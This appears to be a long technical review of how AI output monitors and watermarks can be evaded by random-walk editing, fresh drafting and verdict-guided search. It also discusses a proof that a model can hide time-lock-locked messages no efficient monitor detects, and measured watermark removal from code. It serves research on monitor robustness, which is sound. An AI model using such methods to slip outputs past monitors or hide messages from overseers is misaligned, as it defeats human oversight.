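
Conductance is a poor guide to how long a text with 80 marked words takes to leave the flagged region. The region's conductance is about 0.16, so an average visit lasts about six steps. In the long run, the walk seldom goes far into the region, and about half of its flagged texts have exactly 65 marked words. A text with 80 is much deeper in the region than a typical flagged text, so it takes more than ten times as long to leave.

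If the judge rejects half of all edits at random, every stage takes twice as long, so the expected count reaches 64 after about 152 proposals instead of 76. Levin and Peres prove more generally that if the walk accepts at least a fraction θ of proposals at every text, rejections lengthen the expected time to reach any set by at most a factor of 1/θ. This bound holds even if the rejection rate varies between texts, as long as all edits proposed at the same text are equally likely to be accepted. If the judge objects to particular edits, the effect can be far larger.

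### When the judge prefers flagged wording

Suppose marked words tend to be more useful, so the judge rejects three quarters of the edits that would replace a marked word with an unmarked one and accepts all other edits. In the long run, each position then has a marked word 80% of the time. The starting text, with 80 marked words, is now typical, and edits no longer tend to lower the count. The walk still mixes within several hundred steps, but it takes about 127,000 steps on average to reach a text that passes.

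| Monitor and judge | Flagged share | Mixing time (steps) | Average exit time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts marked words; judge accepts every edit | 0.18% | about 230 | 72 |
| Counts marked words; judge rejects half of all edits at random | 0.18% | about 460 | 144 |
| Counts marked words; judge rejects three quarters of edits that remove one | 99.985% | several hundred | about 127,000 |
| Flags the meaning that all the texts share; judge accepts every edit | 100% | about 230 | never |

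The third row fits a content monitor better than a watermark, whose key picks the marked words without regard to their usefulness.

In the last row, the monitor flags texts for their meaning, and all the texts in the toy space have the same meaning. The flagged region is therefore the whole space, and its conductance is zero, so more editing within the space can't get a text past the monitor. The editor would have to either change the meaning or lower the quality floor to admit texts that leave something out.

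### The flagged share of a fixed monitor

A fixed monitor has no random key to average over, so once the walk has mixed, the flagged share π(F) replaces the false positive rate used in the watermark theorem.

A monitor's false positive rate on random texts can differ greatly from the share of a walk's output that it flags. The first three rows of the table use the same monitor, which has a false positive rate of 0.18% on texts whose words are chosen by coin toss. In the third row, it flags 99.985% of what a fully mixed walk produces, because the judge has changed which texts the walk visits.

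Running many separate walks until they mix, then counting how many final texts the monitor flags, gives a direct estimate of the flagged share. If the monitor flagged none of 300 final texts, the flagged share would be below about 1% with 95% confidence. The estimate applies only to the prompt, editing tool and quality floor used, since changing any of them can change π.

A walk that never leaves F is harder to interpret, because the flagged share may be close to 1 or a bottleneck may separate the walk from a large unflagged region. Walks that start from good unflagged texts can help distinguish these cases. They will soon enter F and stay there if nearly everything is flagged and the walks mix quickly, but they will tend to stay outside if there is a bottleneck.

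### Words that have to change together

Bottlenecks arise when one change is acceptable only if many others have already happened. Levin and Peres give an example with colours on a star-shaped graph, which can be restated as a story set in spring, summer or autumn. The story has 99 details, and each rules out exactly one of the other two seasons, as a ripe harvest could rule out spring. Each edit redraws either one detail or the season, and the judge accepts only consistent stories.

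The story can move from spring to summer only if none of its details rules out summer. In a spring story, each detail rules out summer or autumn with equal probability, so the season can change only when all 99 details rule out the same season. The probability of this is 2⁻⁹⁸, or about one in 3 × 10²⁹. The edit must also pick the season and change it, so the conductance of the set of spring stories is about 1.6 × 10⁻³². A stay in spring lasts more than 10³¹ edits on average, even though some sequence of edits leads from any story to any other.

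A monitor that flags spring stories would therefore be practically impossible to escape by single edits. But the details can vary as freely as the coin tosses in the toy text while the season stays spring. A watermark in those details would wear off within a few hundred edits, so a monitor that looks for it would be easy to escape.

A language model that fills in words can itself create bottlenecks. Sana and colleagues prove that if the model scores the current word at least Δ higher than any replacement that would take the text out of a group, the group's conductance is at most |V| · exp(−Δ/τ), where |V| is the vocabulary size and τ is the temperature. This bound can be tiny at low temperatures.

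### Writing a new text instead

An editor with a capable model can also discard the flagged text and ask for another. If the monitor flags a share f of the good outputs the model writes, and each draft is independent of the others, the expected number of good drafts until one passes is

1/(1 − f).

The expected number of drafts is 10 at f = 0.9, though about one time in ten it takes more than 22. At f = 0.99, the expected number is 100. If only a share s of all drafts is good enough, the expected number rises to 1/(s(1 − f)). A model that can write new drafts from scratch may therefore not need local edits unless f is very close to 1.

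Here f depends on how the model writes, while the flagged share π(F) depends on which texts the walk visits. With a watermark, the two are very different. Suppose the watermarked model chooses the marked word 80% of the time at each position of the toy text. The monitor then flags all but about one in 6,800 of its texts, so the editor would need about 6,800 new drafts to get past the monitor, but only 72 edits. Editing takes fewer steps because coin-toss edits gradually remove the watermark, while each new draft from the same model is watermarked again.

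If the judge prefers marked words, as in the third row of the table, local edits lose much of their advantage. A model that writes texts in the walk's long-run proportions would again need about 6,800 drafts, while the walk would need about 127,000 edits. The walk needs more attempts because each edit changes at most one word, so a failed text is usually followed by a very similar one that also fails. Drafting requires far fewer quality checks and verdicts, but at 100 words per draft the model writes 680,000 words, about five times as many as with edits.

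New drafts have the greatest advantage when there is a bottleneck. If a model picks each of three seasons equally often and the monitor flags only spring stories, getting a story that passes takes 1.5 drafts on average.

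## Whether an unflagged output lies nearby and can be found

An editor can get an output past the monitor while keeping most of its wording only if an unflagged text exists within a small number of changes and a practical search can find it. Under certain conditions, almost every random text has an unflagged text fairly close to it, but a search limited to nearby texts can need an astronomical number of attempts.

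### How close the nearest unflagged output is

The Hamming distance between two texts of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. Suppose an independent random draw fills each of n positions, as in the toy space. Mathematicians call this a product space, and it shows concentration of measure: any set of texts that isn't extremely improbable lies fairly close to almost all the others. If a random text is unflagged with probability at least u, then all but a fraction d of random texts have an unflagged text within

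√((n/2) · ln(1/u)) + √((n/2) · ln(1/d))

changes. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) gives the bound with these constants. The sum is never more than √(n · ln(1/(u · d))), which is the more common form.

For a text of 1,000 words with u and d both at 1%, each term is 48 and the total is 96. So even if the monitor flags 99% of random texts, 99% of random texts are within 96 changes of one that passes. The bound holds whatever rule the monitor uses.

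*A strong converse for stabilizer codes over Pauli channels* (2026) derives the bound in a few lines. Let f be the distance from a text of n words to the nearest unflagged one. Changing one word changes f by at most 1, so by McDiarmid's inequality, f is t or more below its average with probability at most exp(−2t²/n). The same limit applies above the average. At least 1% of texts are unflagged and have f = 0, so the average can't exceed 48. All but 1% of texts are at most another 48 above the average, which puts them within 96 word changes of an unflagged text.

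The bound grows with the square root of n, so it is a smaller share of a longer text. It is 30 words for a 100-word text and 303 for a 10,000-word text. It also depends only weakly on u. If one random text in a million passes, the bound for 1,000 words rises from 96 to 131.

The bound doesn't identify which words to change. Suppose the toy space has 1,000 positions instead of 100, and the monitor passes texts with at most 463 marked words, which is about 1% of random texts. A text with 537 marked words can pass after 74 changes, but only if each one replaces a marked word. An editor who doesn't know the key and changes 74 words at random has about one chance in 10²¹ of choosing only marked words. A random walk that stops at the first unflagged text takes roughly 20,000 edits, and by then the text agrees with the original in only about half its positions. An editor who doesn't need to stay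 close to the original can draw new random texts, and about 100 will be enough.

### An algorithm that finds it

In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) asked whether limited computing power would stop an attacker from finding the nearby points that concentration guarantees. They gave an efficient algorithm for product spaces, but it worked only when the target set was fairly large. In *Computational Concentration of Measure*, Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) removed that restriction and matched the existence bound up to a constant factor.

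Their algorithm can check whether any text is in the target set, which here means getting the monitor's verdict on that text. It can also draw random words for any position. It settles the positions in order, from first to last, and never returns to an earlier one.

At each position, the algorithm estimates the chance that the whole text would pass if random words filled all the later positions. It completes the text at random many times and runs the monitor on each version. The conditional influence of a word is how much it changes this chance, given the words already chosen. The algorithm uses the best available word if that word would multiply the chance by at least e^λ, for a small number λ, or if the original word would divide the chance by at least e^λ. Otherwise it keeps the original word. For 1,000 positions and an unflagged share of 1%, λ is about 0.096, so the algorithm acts on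 gains or losses of about 10% or more.

The number of changes stays small because the chance can't rise above 100%. Going from 1% to 100% adds 4.6 to its natural logarithm. Each change adds at least 0.096, while the positions left alone lower the logarithm by at most about 4.6 in total on average. The changes can therefore add at most about 9.2 on average, and dividing that by 0.096 gives an average of at most 96 changes. A second bound in the paper puts the number below about 192 in 99% of cases. Both figures assume exact estimates of the chance.

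Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's earlier rule measured a word's influence by subtraction and acted only if the word changed the chance by at least about 1/√n, which is three percentage points for 1,000 positions. A word that cut the chance from 1% to zero would lower it by only one point, so the algorithm would keep the word and fail. Measuring influence as a ratio avoids this failure.

The running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of n/(u · d), but it can still be far too long. Estimating a 1% chance to within a tenth of its value takes about 10,000 random completions, and the algorithm needs such estimates for the candidate words at each position. The settings in the proof are much stricter and require more than 10¹⁸ samples per estimate for 1,000 positions.

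### Why probing nearby can fail

Etesami and colleagues also proved that simpler methods can't do this efficiently, including a non-adaptive method in which the editor lists all the texts to test before seeing any verdicts.

Etesami and colleagues' proof uses a monitor much like the toy one, except that it flags a text if more than half its n words are marked. About half of all random texts pass this monitor, so an editor succeeds about half the time without changing anything. They proved that an editor can't do appreciably better by testing a list of nearby texts, unless the number of texts grows faster than every fixed power of n. Here "nearby" means within n^(1−c) changes, for some fixed c above zero. The paper describes its lower bounds as exponential, but the theorem as stated only rules out polynomial numbers of tests.

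Changes made without the key are about as likely to add marked words as to remove them. A random text often has about √n/2 more marked words than the monitor allows, but m such changes typically shift the count by only about √m. The table shows the chance that √n such changes are enough to remove an excess of √n/2.

| Words in text | Words changed | Chance that the new text passes |
|---|---|---|
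| 1,000 | 32 | about 1 in 190 |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 1 in 2.4 million |
| 100,000 | 316 | about 1 in 10¹⁹ |

At essay length, a few hundred attempts would often be enough to get past this lenient monitor. The lower bound matters for much longer texts or for monitors that flag a larger share of texts.

Using each verdict to choose the next test doesn't help an editor who tests only texts close enough to accept. Every verdict is "flagged" until the search succeeds, so the editor could have written the whole list of tests in advance. An efficient method that works against every monitor with a given unflagged share therefore has to test some texts that are too far away to accept. The algorithm does this from the start, since its first estimates come from texts with random words in almost every position. Over many such texts, those with a marked word in a given position pass slightly less often,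 which gradually reveals the key.

So a monitor that returns only verdicts gives a quality-checked walk no guidance on which edits to make until the walk has left the flagged region. A score can guide edits sooner because it can change while the text is still flagged. This fits the tests by Milis and colleagues, in which token scores helped the editor far more than verdicts did against one watermark. The lower bound also does not cover an editor who submits unrelated texts to a public detector to learn what the detector responds to.

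Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, proved lower bounds on the number of queries an attacker needs, even if it can query any point and adapt to the answers. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows how the classifier was trained, but not on which examples. After the queries, it must commit to a rule for altering inputs that does at least half as well as the best possible attack. Each yes-or-no answer can at most double the number of rules the attacker chooses between, so a classifier whose weak spots are hard to predict requires many queries. For a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example, on an artificial two-dimensional task, the number of queries needed grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. This is a much weaker barrier than exponential growth, and an editor with unrestricted access could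 still learn a monitor that took 10,000 queries.

All these lower bounds allow for monitors that are easy to get past. For instance, the two refusals that Pinneri and Louizos tested were short and similar in meaning, but fell on opposite sides of a guard model's cutoff.

### What carries over to language

Words in real text depend on one another. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that language models predict text better the more of the preceding text they see, up to about 10,000 characters. They take this as evidence of direct dependencies across that distance. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) measures how much one symbol in a text reveals about another. In natural languages, this falls from about 2 bits for neighbouring symbols to between 0.1 and 0.5 bits for symbols 512 apart.

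Concentration can still hold when variables are weakly dependent. *Concentration of measure without independence* (2016) reviews and extends results for this case, and *Concentration inequalities for dependent Random variables via the martingale method* gives a bound in Hamming distance that depends on how quickly the influence between positions fades with distance. In text this influence fades slowly, so these results may give only a weak bound, or none.

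Dependence can increase the distance, as in the example of the story with a season and 99 matching details. If the monitor flags only spring stories, two thirds of all stories pass. If the elements were independent, all but 1% of stories would be within 20 changes of one that passes. But a typical spring story needs more than 45 changes, because every detail that rules out the new season has to change too.

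Etesami and colleagues have a version for dependent sequences. It requires sampling a random next word given the words so far, which a language model can do. But after the algorithm overrides a word, the model generates the rest of the text anew. The theorem limits the number of overrides but not the distance from the original, so the final text may have little in common with it. For someone who can run the model and query the monitor freely, it is simpler to draw about 1/u complete texts and keep one that passes. The theorem is more useful for an attacker who can override only a few steps of a process that other people run, such as a protocol in which many parties jointly toss a coin.

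Concentration also may not apply to the starting text. It covers all but a fraction d of random texts, and a flagged output may be one of the exceptions. In the toy space of 100 positions, a watermarked text with 80 marked words is far from typical, since coin tosses would produce 80 or more only about once in 1.8 billion texts. Drawing the random texts from the model's own distribution would make the starting text typical, but the words would then no longer be independent.

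The theorem also doesn't account for quality. If a text counts as a success only when it both passes the monitor and reads well, the bound becomes useless, because good texts are a tiny share of all strings. Scheibner and colleagues used an alphabet of 93 characters, which allows about 2⁶⁵³⁹ strings of 1,000 characters. Even if English carried one bit of information per character, which is more than their models suggest for long texts, only about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of those strings would be typical English. With a success probability that small, the bound is over 1,400 changes, more than the number of characters in the text. The algorithm would also fail, because its random completions would practically never be readable.

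The existence result does apply to the part of a text that can vary freely. In Every's 55-word example, eight words had a good substitute. A 1,000-word text with the same proportion would have about 145 such positions. If the choices were independent and equally good, and a random set of choices passed the monitor 1% of the time, an unflagged version would usually be within 37 substitutions. That is plausible for a watermark carried by word choice, though a starting text that the watermark made atypical could need more substitutions. A content monitor may flag every combination of the available substitutions.

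The argument against nearby probing holds without these assumptions, because it requires only that the monitor give the same answer every time until the search succeeds. This is true for real essays and programs as well as coin tosses. Quality checks don't change the argument, because knowing which texts are good doesn't show which ones will pass the monitor.

### Harm that an efficient monitor cannot detect

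A monitor can also fail without anyone editing its input. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any language model whose output is varied enough, there is a second model and a definition of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful, but no efficient output monitor can distinguish them from the first model's harmless ones. This holds even if the monitor can run for longer than the model.

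The proof relies on a cryptographic assumption about time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. The puzzle is to compute r^(2^t) modulo N, where N is the product of two secret primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. The assumption is that anyone else has to square r about t times in succession, even with many computers running in parallel. Nobody has proved this, but it has held up for decades. A large quantum computer would break it.

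A language model uses random bits to choose among possible words. Ball and colleagues devised a way to recover those bits from the finished text. Their harmful model replaces the random bits with a message locked by a puzzle. The locked message looks random, so the text reads like ordinary output. A keyed watermark also controls the model's random choices, but its detector has the key, whereas a monitor here would have to solve the puzzle.

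In this proof, harm is a score for each output, set by the outside world, that neither the model nor the monitor can look up. The constructed score depends on the message inside the puzzle, which would take anyone far too long to solve. A human reader would see only harmless text and couldn't use the message. An easier puzzle would make the harm more realistic but would also give a slower monitor a chance to solve it.

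Ball and colleagues acknowledge that such models are contrived, but reply that theoretical weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks later, and cite the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. Secret messages between a model and an accomplice with a key would be a more realistic use of the same idea. But the harmful answers that content monitors usually look for have to make sense to the person who receives them, so a monitor can read the harmful text too. The construction also offers little to someone making local edits, because changing a word would usually alter the recovered bits and destroy the hidden message.

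### Policies that no monitor can enforce exactly

Ball and colleagues' result concerns monitors with limited time. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) studied monitors with no time limit. They proved that if a model can produce any finite string, a perfect monitor, which blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one, exists exactly when the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm always determines whether a given string is forbidden. The proof is short because a perfect monitor would itself be such an algorithm.

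No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it ever performs a harmful action, so a ban on such programs is undecidable, unlike a ban on certain phrases. A program could run some other computation first and perform the harmful action only if that computation finishes. Deciding whether all such programs are harmful would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. For an undecidable policy, every monitor misclassifies infinitely many outputs, and one that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

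These conclusions hold only when the possibilities are unlimited. If outputs have a maximum length, only finitely many are forbidden, so a perfect monitor exists in principle as a list of them, although there may be no general method for compiling it. If every program a model writes is certain to stop within a known number of steps, a monitor can run each one to check what it does. If the harm is a specified action, a system that observes every action and can stop it in time can enforce the ban exactly, without having to predict the program's behavior from its text.

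A monitor can make infinitely many errors and still have a low error rate. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed distribution of outputs and any tolerance above zero, there is a monitor that blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks less than that share of outputs. It can pass a long enough list of permitted outputs and block the rest. But a low average error rate does not protect against someone who searches for the errors. If one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds a fifth of the time, at least one use in 5,000 produces a forbidden output that passes, whatever the average error rate in ordinary use.

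Neither of these worst-case theorems determines how close a monitor's errors are to a particular flagged answer, or how often they occur in ordinary use, so both must be measured. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) tested several current models with simple output filters in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. As they let the filters make more queries, the rate of harmful outputs fell and then levelled off above zero. They used keywords to label outputs as harmful, and some of the filters also used keywords. The remaining harm may therefore be due to crude filters or mislabelled outputs, and is not evidence that real harmful text is computationally hard to recognise.

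## How fast edits mix in real text and in programs

The watermark theorem assumes that edits mix fast. Two studies have tried to establish how fast they mix, one for short English texts and one for computer programs.

### Redrawing one word at a time

The walk that Sana and colleagues studied, which repeatedly blanks out a word and fills it in again, uses masked language models. These predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. The main example is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Each step picks a position at random, and the replacement may be the same token again. The model gives each possible token a score s(a), and the chance of drawing token a is

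exp(s(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(s(b)/τ),

where τ is the temperature. At τ = 1 the model uses the probabilities it learned in training, and close to zero it almost always picks its favourite token.

This walk has no prompt and no judge, and it can reach every string of tokens, good or bad. Only the model's tendency to choose likely words keeps the text readable. The results therefore describe how a common kind of editing tool moves without a quality check.

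The model's scores also don't show where such a walk will spend its time, so someone has to run the walk to find its flagged share. If the scores all came from a single probability for each whole text, the order in which two words were changed wouldn't affect how much more likely the new text was than the old one. In the five masked models that Sana and colleagues tested, the two orders typically gave values for this that differed by a factor of about two.

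### When the walk mixes quickly

The n log n bound applies only if words influence one another weakly. The influence of one position on another is the largest change that replacing the first word can make to the model's probabilities for the second. Let α be the largest total influence that all the other positions have on any one position. If α is below 1, a text of n tokens mixes to within a tolerance ε after at most

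n/(1 − α) · (ln n + ln(1/ε))

steps. For 100 tokens, α = 0.5 and a tolerance of 1/4, that is about 1,200 steps.

To see why, suppose two copies of the walk start from different texts, redraw the same position at each step and choose the same word whenever they can. They choose different words only when the surrounding words differ. When α is below 1, redrawing removes differences faster than the remaining differences create new ones, so the two texts eventually become identical and the starting texts no longer matter.

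Raising the temperature weakens the influence of words on one another, but the proof needs a very high temperature. On a 14-token sentence, Sana and colleagues estimated α to be at least 1.04 at τ = 10 and at least 0.94 at τ = 11. Because these are lower limits, the proof can apply only above a temperature of about 10, and possibly only well above it. The model's output is nonsense above τ = 2, and at τ = 10 it is a string of unrelated words and fragments.

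In experiments, fast mixing began at much lower temperatures. Sana and colleagues started pairs of walks from unrelated passages, coupled them as in the argument above, and ran them for up to 10,000 steps on RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. At low temperatures the two texts never became identical. They began to merge quickly at temperatures of around 1.5 to 2, and somewhat higher for longer texts. Fast merging is good evidence of fast mixing, but failure to merge is weaker evidence of slow mixing, because two walks can settle into the same distribution without ever reaching the same text at the same step.

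Sana and colleagues suggest that proof and experiment differ because the walk soon leaves coherent text and spends most of its time among incoherent strings, whose words constrain one another less. The value of α comes from the worst case, coherent text, where each word is nearly determined by the rest. If this is right, the measured fast mixing happened mostly among texts that any quality judge would reject. A judge would keep the walk in coherent text, so we can't assume the measured speeds apply to a quality-checked walk.

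Even at τ = 1, where BERT often produces readable sentences, the text drifts from its original topic, so an essay edited this way would no longer answer its prompt. In 50 walks of 10,000 steps, a classifier's average score for the original topic fell from 0.83 to 0.04 for texts about food, and from 0.85 to 0.15 for texts about technology.

### Traps

Some groups of texts, which Sana and colleagues call basins, are hard for the walk to leave. The earlier bound on a group's conductance, |V| · exp(−Δ/τ), also limits the chance that a single step from any text in a basin leaves it. Here |V| is the vocabulary size, τ is the temperature, and Δ is the margin by which the current word leads any word that would take the text out of the basin. For BERT, which has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, a margin of 20 and a temperature of 1 give a bound of about one in 16,000. But if the margin is less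 than about 10.3 times the temperature, the bound is above 1 and gives no information.

All the traps that Sana and colleagues found had margins too small for the bound to be useful. In 30 walks of 10,000 steps at τ = 1, they detected 17 traps, which lasted between 150 and 4,950 steps, with an average of 671. The trap that lasted longest was a string of 15 full stops, and the walk redrew each one about 330 times before it left the trap. Another was a sentence about the theme song for *Jesus Christ Superstar*, which lasted 650 steps.

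The theorem's condition failed in 13 of the 17 traps because at least one word was not the model's first choice, but the rest of the sentence still held the text in place. One walk spent more than 3,000 steps among four traps that were all versions of a stock sentence about population density. This resembles the earlier example of the story whose details vary while its season stays the same.

A trap that takes several hundred steps to escape delays an editor that can make thousands of edits, but doesn't stop it. Sana and colleagues give an example of a much slower basin, the texts of 100 tokens with at least 90 exclamation marks. In all 200 texts they sampled at the edge of this basin, the next edit was more likely to add an exclamation mark than to remove one. They conclude that escape time grows exponentially with text length, but they checked only one length, and only texts at the edge.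 A quality judge would never have accepted these texts or the full stops.

At low temperatures the text keeps its meaning because it hardly changes. A passage about rabies stayed very close to its original meaning for thousands of steps at τ = 0.1, and at τ = 0.01 the wording barely changed in 10,000 steps. An editor who relied on the masked model alone would have to accept either very little change or text that deteriorates. Adding a quality check can avoid this tradeoff, since the editor can propose bold changes and discard the bad ones. How quickly such a walk would mix depends on how many proposals pass the check, which these experiments didn't measure.

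### How often a random edit leaves a program working

For programs, researchers have measured this survival rate directly with test suites, which are collections of inputs paired with the results a correct program should produce. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) define a program's mutational robustness as the share of random small changes after which it still compiles and passes all its tests. They copied, deleted or swapped pieces of code in 22 programs, changing only code that the tests run. On average, 36.8% of the changes left every test passing, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%.

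Tests that miss faults could inflate these figures. The rate was 43.7% for everyday software, whose tests ran well under half the code, and 26.7% for four small sorting programs whose tests covered every instruction. Schulte and colleagues also examined 35 passing altered versions of one sorting program, and all 35 sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spacing of their output, and ten changed internal values that had no effect on the result. The tests for large programs are less thorough, so some of the changes that pass them probably introduce faults.

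Schulte and colleagues then ran an experiment close to a quality-checked walk. They started with a sorting program of under 200 instructions, kept a population of 100 versions, and discarded every change that failed a test. After 250 rounds they had 100 working programs, each 250 accepted changes away from the original. Further changes were more likely to pass than at the start, even when the programs weren't allowed to grow. Part of that increase may come from keeping a population, because versions that tolerate change leave more descendants.

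Testing after every change matters more as the changes add up. Petke, Alexander and colleagues (2023), in *Program transformation landscapes for automated program modification using Gin*, edited ten Java programs of up to 500,000 lines. Between 12% and 34% of single-statement edits passed the tests. When five edits were made with no test in between, only 2–6% of the sequences passed. If the edits had been independent, fewer than 0.5% of the sequences would have passed, so harmless edits are probably concentrated in certain parts of a program. A walk that tests each edit would need about 15 to 42 proposals to get five accepted edits, if the pass rate stayed the same.

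Edits written by a language model can pass more often than random ones. *Large language model based mutations in genetic improvement* (Brownlee, Callan and colleagues, 2025) found that 77% of GPT-3.5's edits to five Java projects passed, compared with 12% of random statement edits. The rates for two smaller models were 31% and 7%. But the models repeated edits more often than random editing did. *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models* (Brownlee, Callan and colleagues, 2023), which reported an earlier test on one of these projects, counted 292 passing edits from GPT-3.5's most successful prompt, of which only 154 were distinct. A tool can therefore have a high acceptance rate and still produce few new programs.

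None of these rates shows that a walk can get from any working program to any other. Deletions passed most often in Petke and colleagues' study, with a median of 30.2%, but a deletion can be irreversible because the copying edit can't restore a statement once its last copy is gone. Some changes also work only together. *Neutrality and epistasis in program space* (2018), a study of networks of working programs, attributes 9% of the repairs it found for one program to favourable interactions between random edits. Schulte and colleagues left open whether the working versions of a program form one connected space. They suggested measuring a mixing time but didn't measure one.

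### Edits that cannot change what a program does

An editor can do without the judge and avoid one-way edits by using only changes that are certain to preserve a program's behaviour and that another permitted change can undo. One such change is renaming a variable everywhere at once, which avoids the broken, half-renamed versions in between. *Disappearing Ink* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) bases a theory of watermark removal on such changes.

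Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that the general watermark theorem fits code badly because it assumes a quality judge. Correctness, like harmfulness, is undecidable for programs in general, and writing good tests for even one task can take more work than writing the program. With behaviour-preserving rules, the editor needs no judge, because a program that starts out correct stays correct. But the rules preserve only behaviour, and software that rewrites code in this way often makes it harder to read. They acknowledge that they didn't measure readability or ease of maintenance. Quality is unchanged for someone who only has to run the program, but it may be lower for a programmer who has to maintain it.

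Applying the rules repeatedly to a starting program can produce a set of other programs. Since every change can be undone, the walk can get from any program in this set to any other by going back through the starting program. If one rule leaves the program unchanged and program length is limited, the walk converges to a single stationary distribution within the set.

Reversibility also means that two such sets can't partly overlap. If they shared a program, the walk could pass through it from one set to the other, so they would be the same set. So the rules divide all the correct programs for a prompt into separate spaces. For example, two programs that sort a list by different methods will usually be in different spaces, because renaming variables and rearranging expressions doesn't turn one method into the other.

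The paper gives an upper bound on the mixing time within a space. For a program of length l, it is of the order of

l² · ln(1/ε) + l³.

The proof assumes that the places where edits can happen are fixed, don't overlap and never disappear. Real programs break this assumption, for instance when an edit deletes a block that contains a variable the walk could have renamed. The bound is also very loose. For a length of 275, l³ is about 21 million, before multiplying by an unspecified constant, while 100 steps were enough in the experiments described below. The proof uses the same route-counting method that gave a limit of 350,000 steps for the toy space, although the true figure was about 230. If the places to edit were independent, a program would behave much like the toy space and mix in roughly l log l steps.

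### The assumption about separate spaces

A walk that never leaves its space could fail to remove a watermark if the key influenced which space the program was in. The earlier bound of mα, for m islands and a false positive rate of α, doesn't help when the number of spaces is huge. Zhang, Li and colleagues instead assume what they call distribution consistency, meaning that a detector's results have the same distribution within each space as over all correct programs. Under this assumption, the detector flags a fully mixed program only as often as it flags ordinary code.

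The assumption is plausible for the watermarks they studied, which, like Claude's, depend on short runs of tokens. The features that all programs in a space share, such as the overall method, have little to do with these runs.

The assumption was tested on 1,620 Python programs that passed their tests and carried a strong watermark, scoring on average 5.9 standard deviations above what unmarked code would score. Each program was the starting point for 30 separate walks of 100 steps, and a statistical test compared the 30 final scores with those of ordinary code. It found no significant difference for 1,557 programs, or 96.11%. If the assumption held exactly, a test at this 5% level would still find a difference for about 81 programs by chance, and it found one for 63. Thirty scores are too few to rule out a modest bias for any one program, but a sizeable bias for most of them would have produced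 many more significant differences. The result also shows that 100 steps removed the watermark signal, whether or not the walks had fully mixed by then.

### Detection after the edits

The paper measures detection by AUROC, the area under the curve that plots a detector's true positive rate against its false positive rate as the threshold varies. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked program scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

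Zhang, Li and colleagues tested three published watermarks on programs that two models wrote in two languages. They edited the programs with four existing rewriting tools. Before the edits, some watermark settings reached an AUROC above 0.9 while the model kept more than 80% of its usual success rate on the tasks. After the edits, AUROC clustered around 0.5, and with the strongest tool for each language it never exceeded 0.6. Across all four tools, 9 of 1,280 results fell outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6, and in all nine the watermark had already lowered the model's success rate by at least a fifth.

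Most of these tools apply a fixed series of changes, so they test the theory only indirectly. The random walk itself gave nearly the same result. Across 43 settings and 11,118 watermarked programs, the average AUROC after the walk was 0.512, and every program that had passed its tests before the walk still passed.

Other comparisons, all with existing tools, suggest that the result doesn't depend on short programs, a particular choice of unmarked code or a weak watermark:

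| Watermarked code | AUROC before edits | AUROC after edits |
|---|---|---|
| Short Python programs, compared with four kinds of unmarked code (average) | 0.804 | 0.518 |
| Changes to large software projects (average of seven settings) | 0.612 | 0.491 |
| Idealised watermark that picks the best-marked working program from 500 drafts | 0.975 | 0.509 |

The figures for large projects are the least informative because the watermark was hard to detect there even before anyone edited the code. The idealised watermark is more informative because its signal is far clearer than a practical scheme could achieve without lowering quality. The edits remove this signal just as thoroughly because it is still in short runs of tokens.

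### Exact equivalents and near-equivalents

Programs are easier to edit this way than prose because their text can change a great deal while their behaviour stays exactly the same. Renaming a variable doesn't affect how a program runs, however many other names have changed, so the choices are nearly independent, as in the toy space. Prose has few exact equivalents. Replacing one word changes which others fit, and slight losses of meaning can build up over hundreds of edits unless a judge notices them. The available evidence is consistent with this. After 100 steps, the scores of watermarked programs looked like those of ordinary code, while Harel-Canada and colleagues could still trace edited prose to its source after hundreds of edits.

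The comparison is imperfect. The code experiments tested whether a walk removes a watermark, which can happen long before the walk mixes, and the walk explored only different ways of writing one program. Nobody has shown that small edits mix quickly over all the correct programs for a prompt, though removing a watermark from the surface of the code doesn't require this.

The same rules don't work against a detector that responds only to features they leave unchanged. Zhang, Li and colleagues sketch, but did not build or test, a watermark whose key influences which library functions a program calls when several would work. Rewriting tools generally leave those calls alone, so the detector would give every program in a space the same result, and distribution consistency would fail. An editor who knows the libraries could swap one function for an equivalent, but the researchers expect this to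 be difficult because it takes about as much knowledge as writing the code. That is less of an obstacle now that capable coding models are widely available.

A content monitor that judges a program by its behaviour is harder to evade. If it flags any program that deletes a user's files, behaviour-preserving edits can't change whether a program is flagged. The flagged region therefore consists of whole spaces and the walk never leaves it, as with the toy monitor that flags a shared meaning. This holds only if the monitor's verdict depends on behaviour. A monitor that reads the code and predicts what it will do may change its prediction when the wording changes, and one that runs the program can miss harm that occurs only on inputs it didn't try.

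## Experiments with quality-checked walks against watermarks

Two teams have run quality-checked walks on watermarked English prose and reached opposite conclusions. Zhang and colleagues reported that their walks removed all three text watermarks they tried, with little loss of quality. Harel-Canada and colleagues ran a larger set of walks and concluded that watermarks are much more robust than the theorem suggests. Much of the disagreement comes from how each team counted successes and measured quality.

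### Walks on news articles

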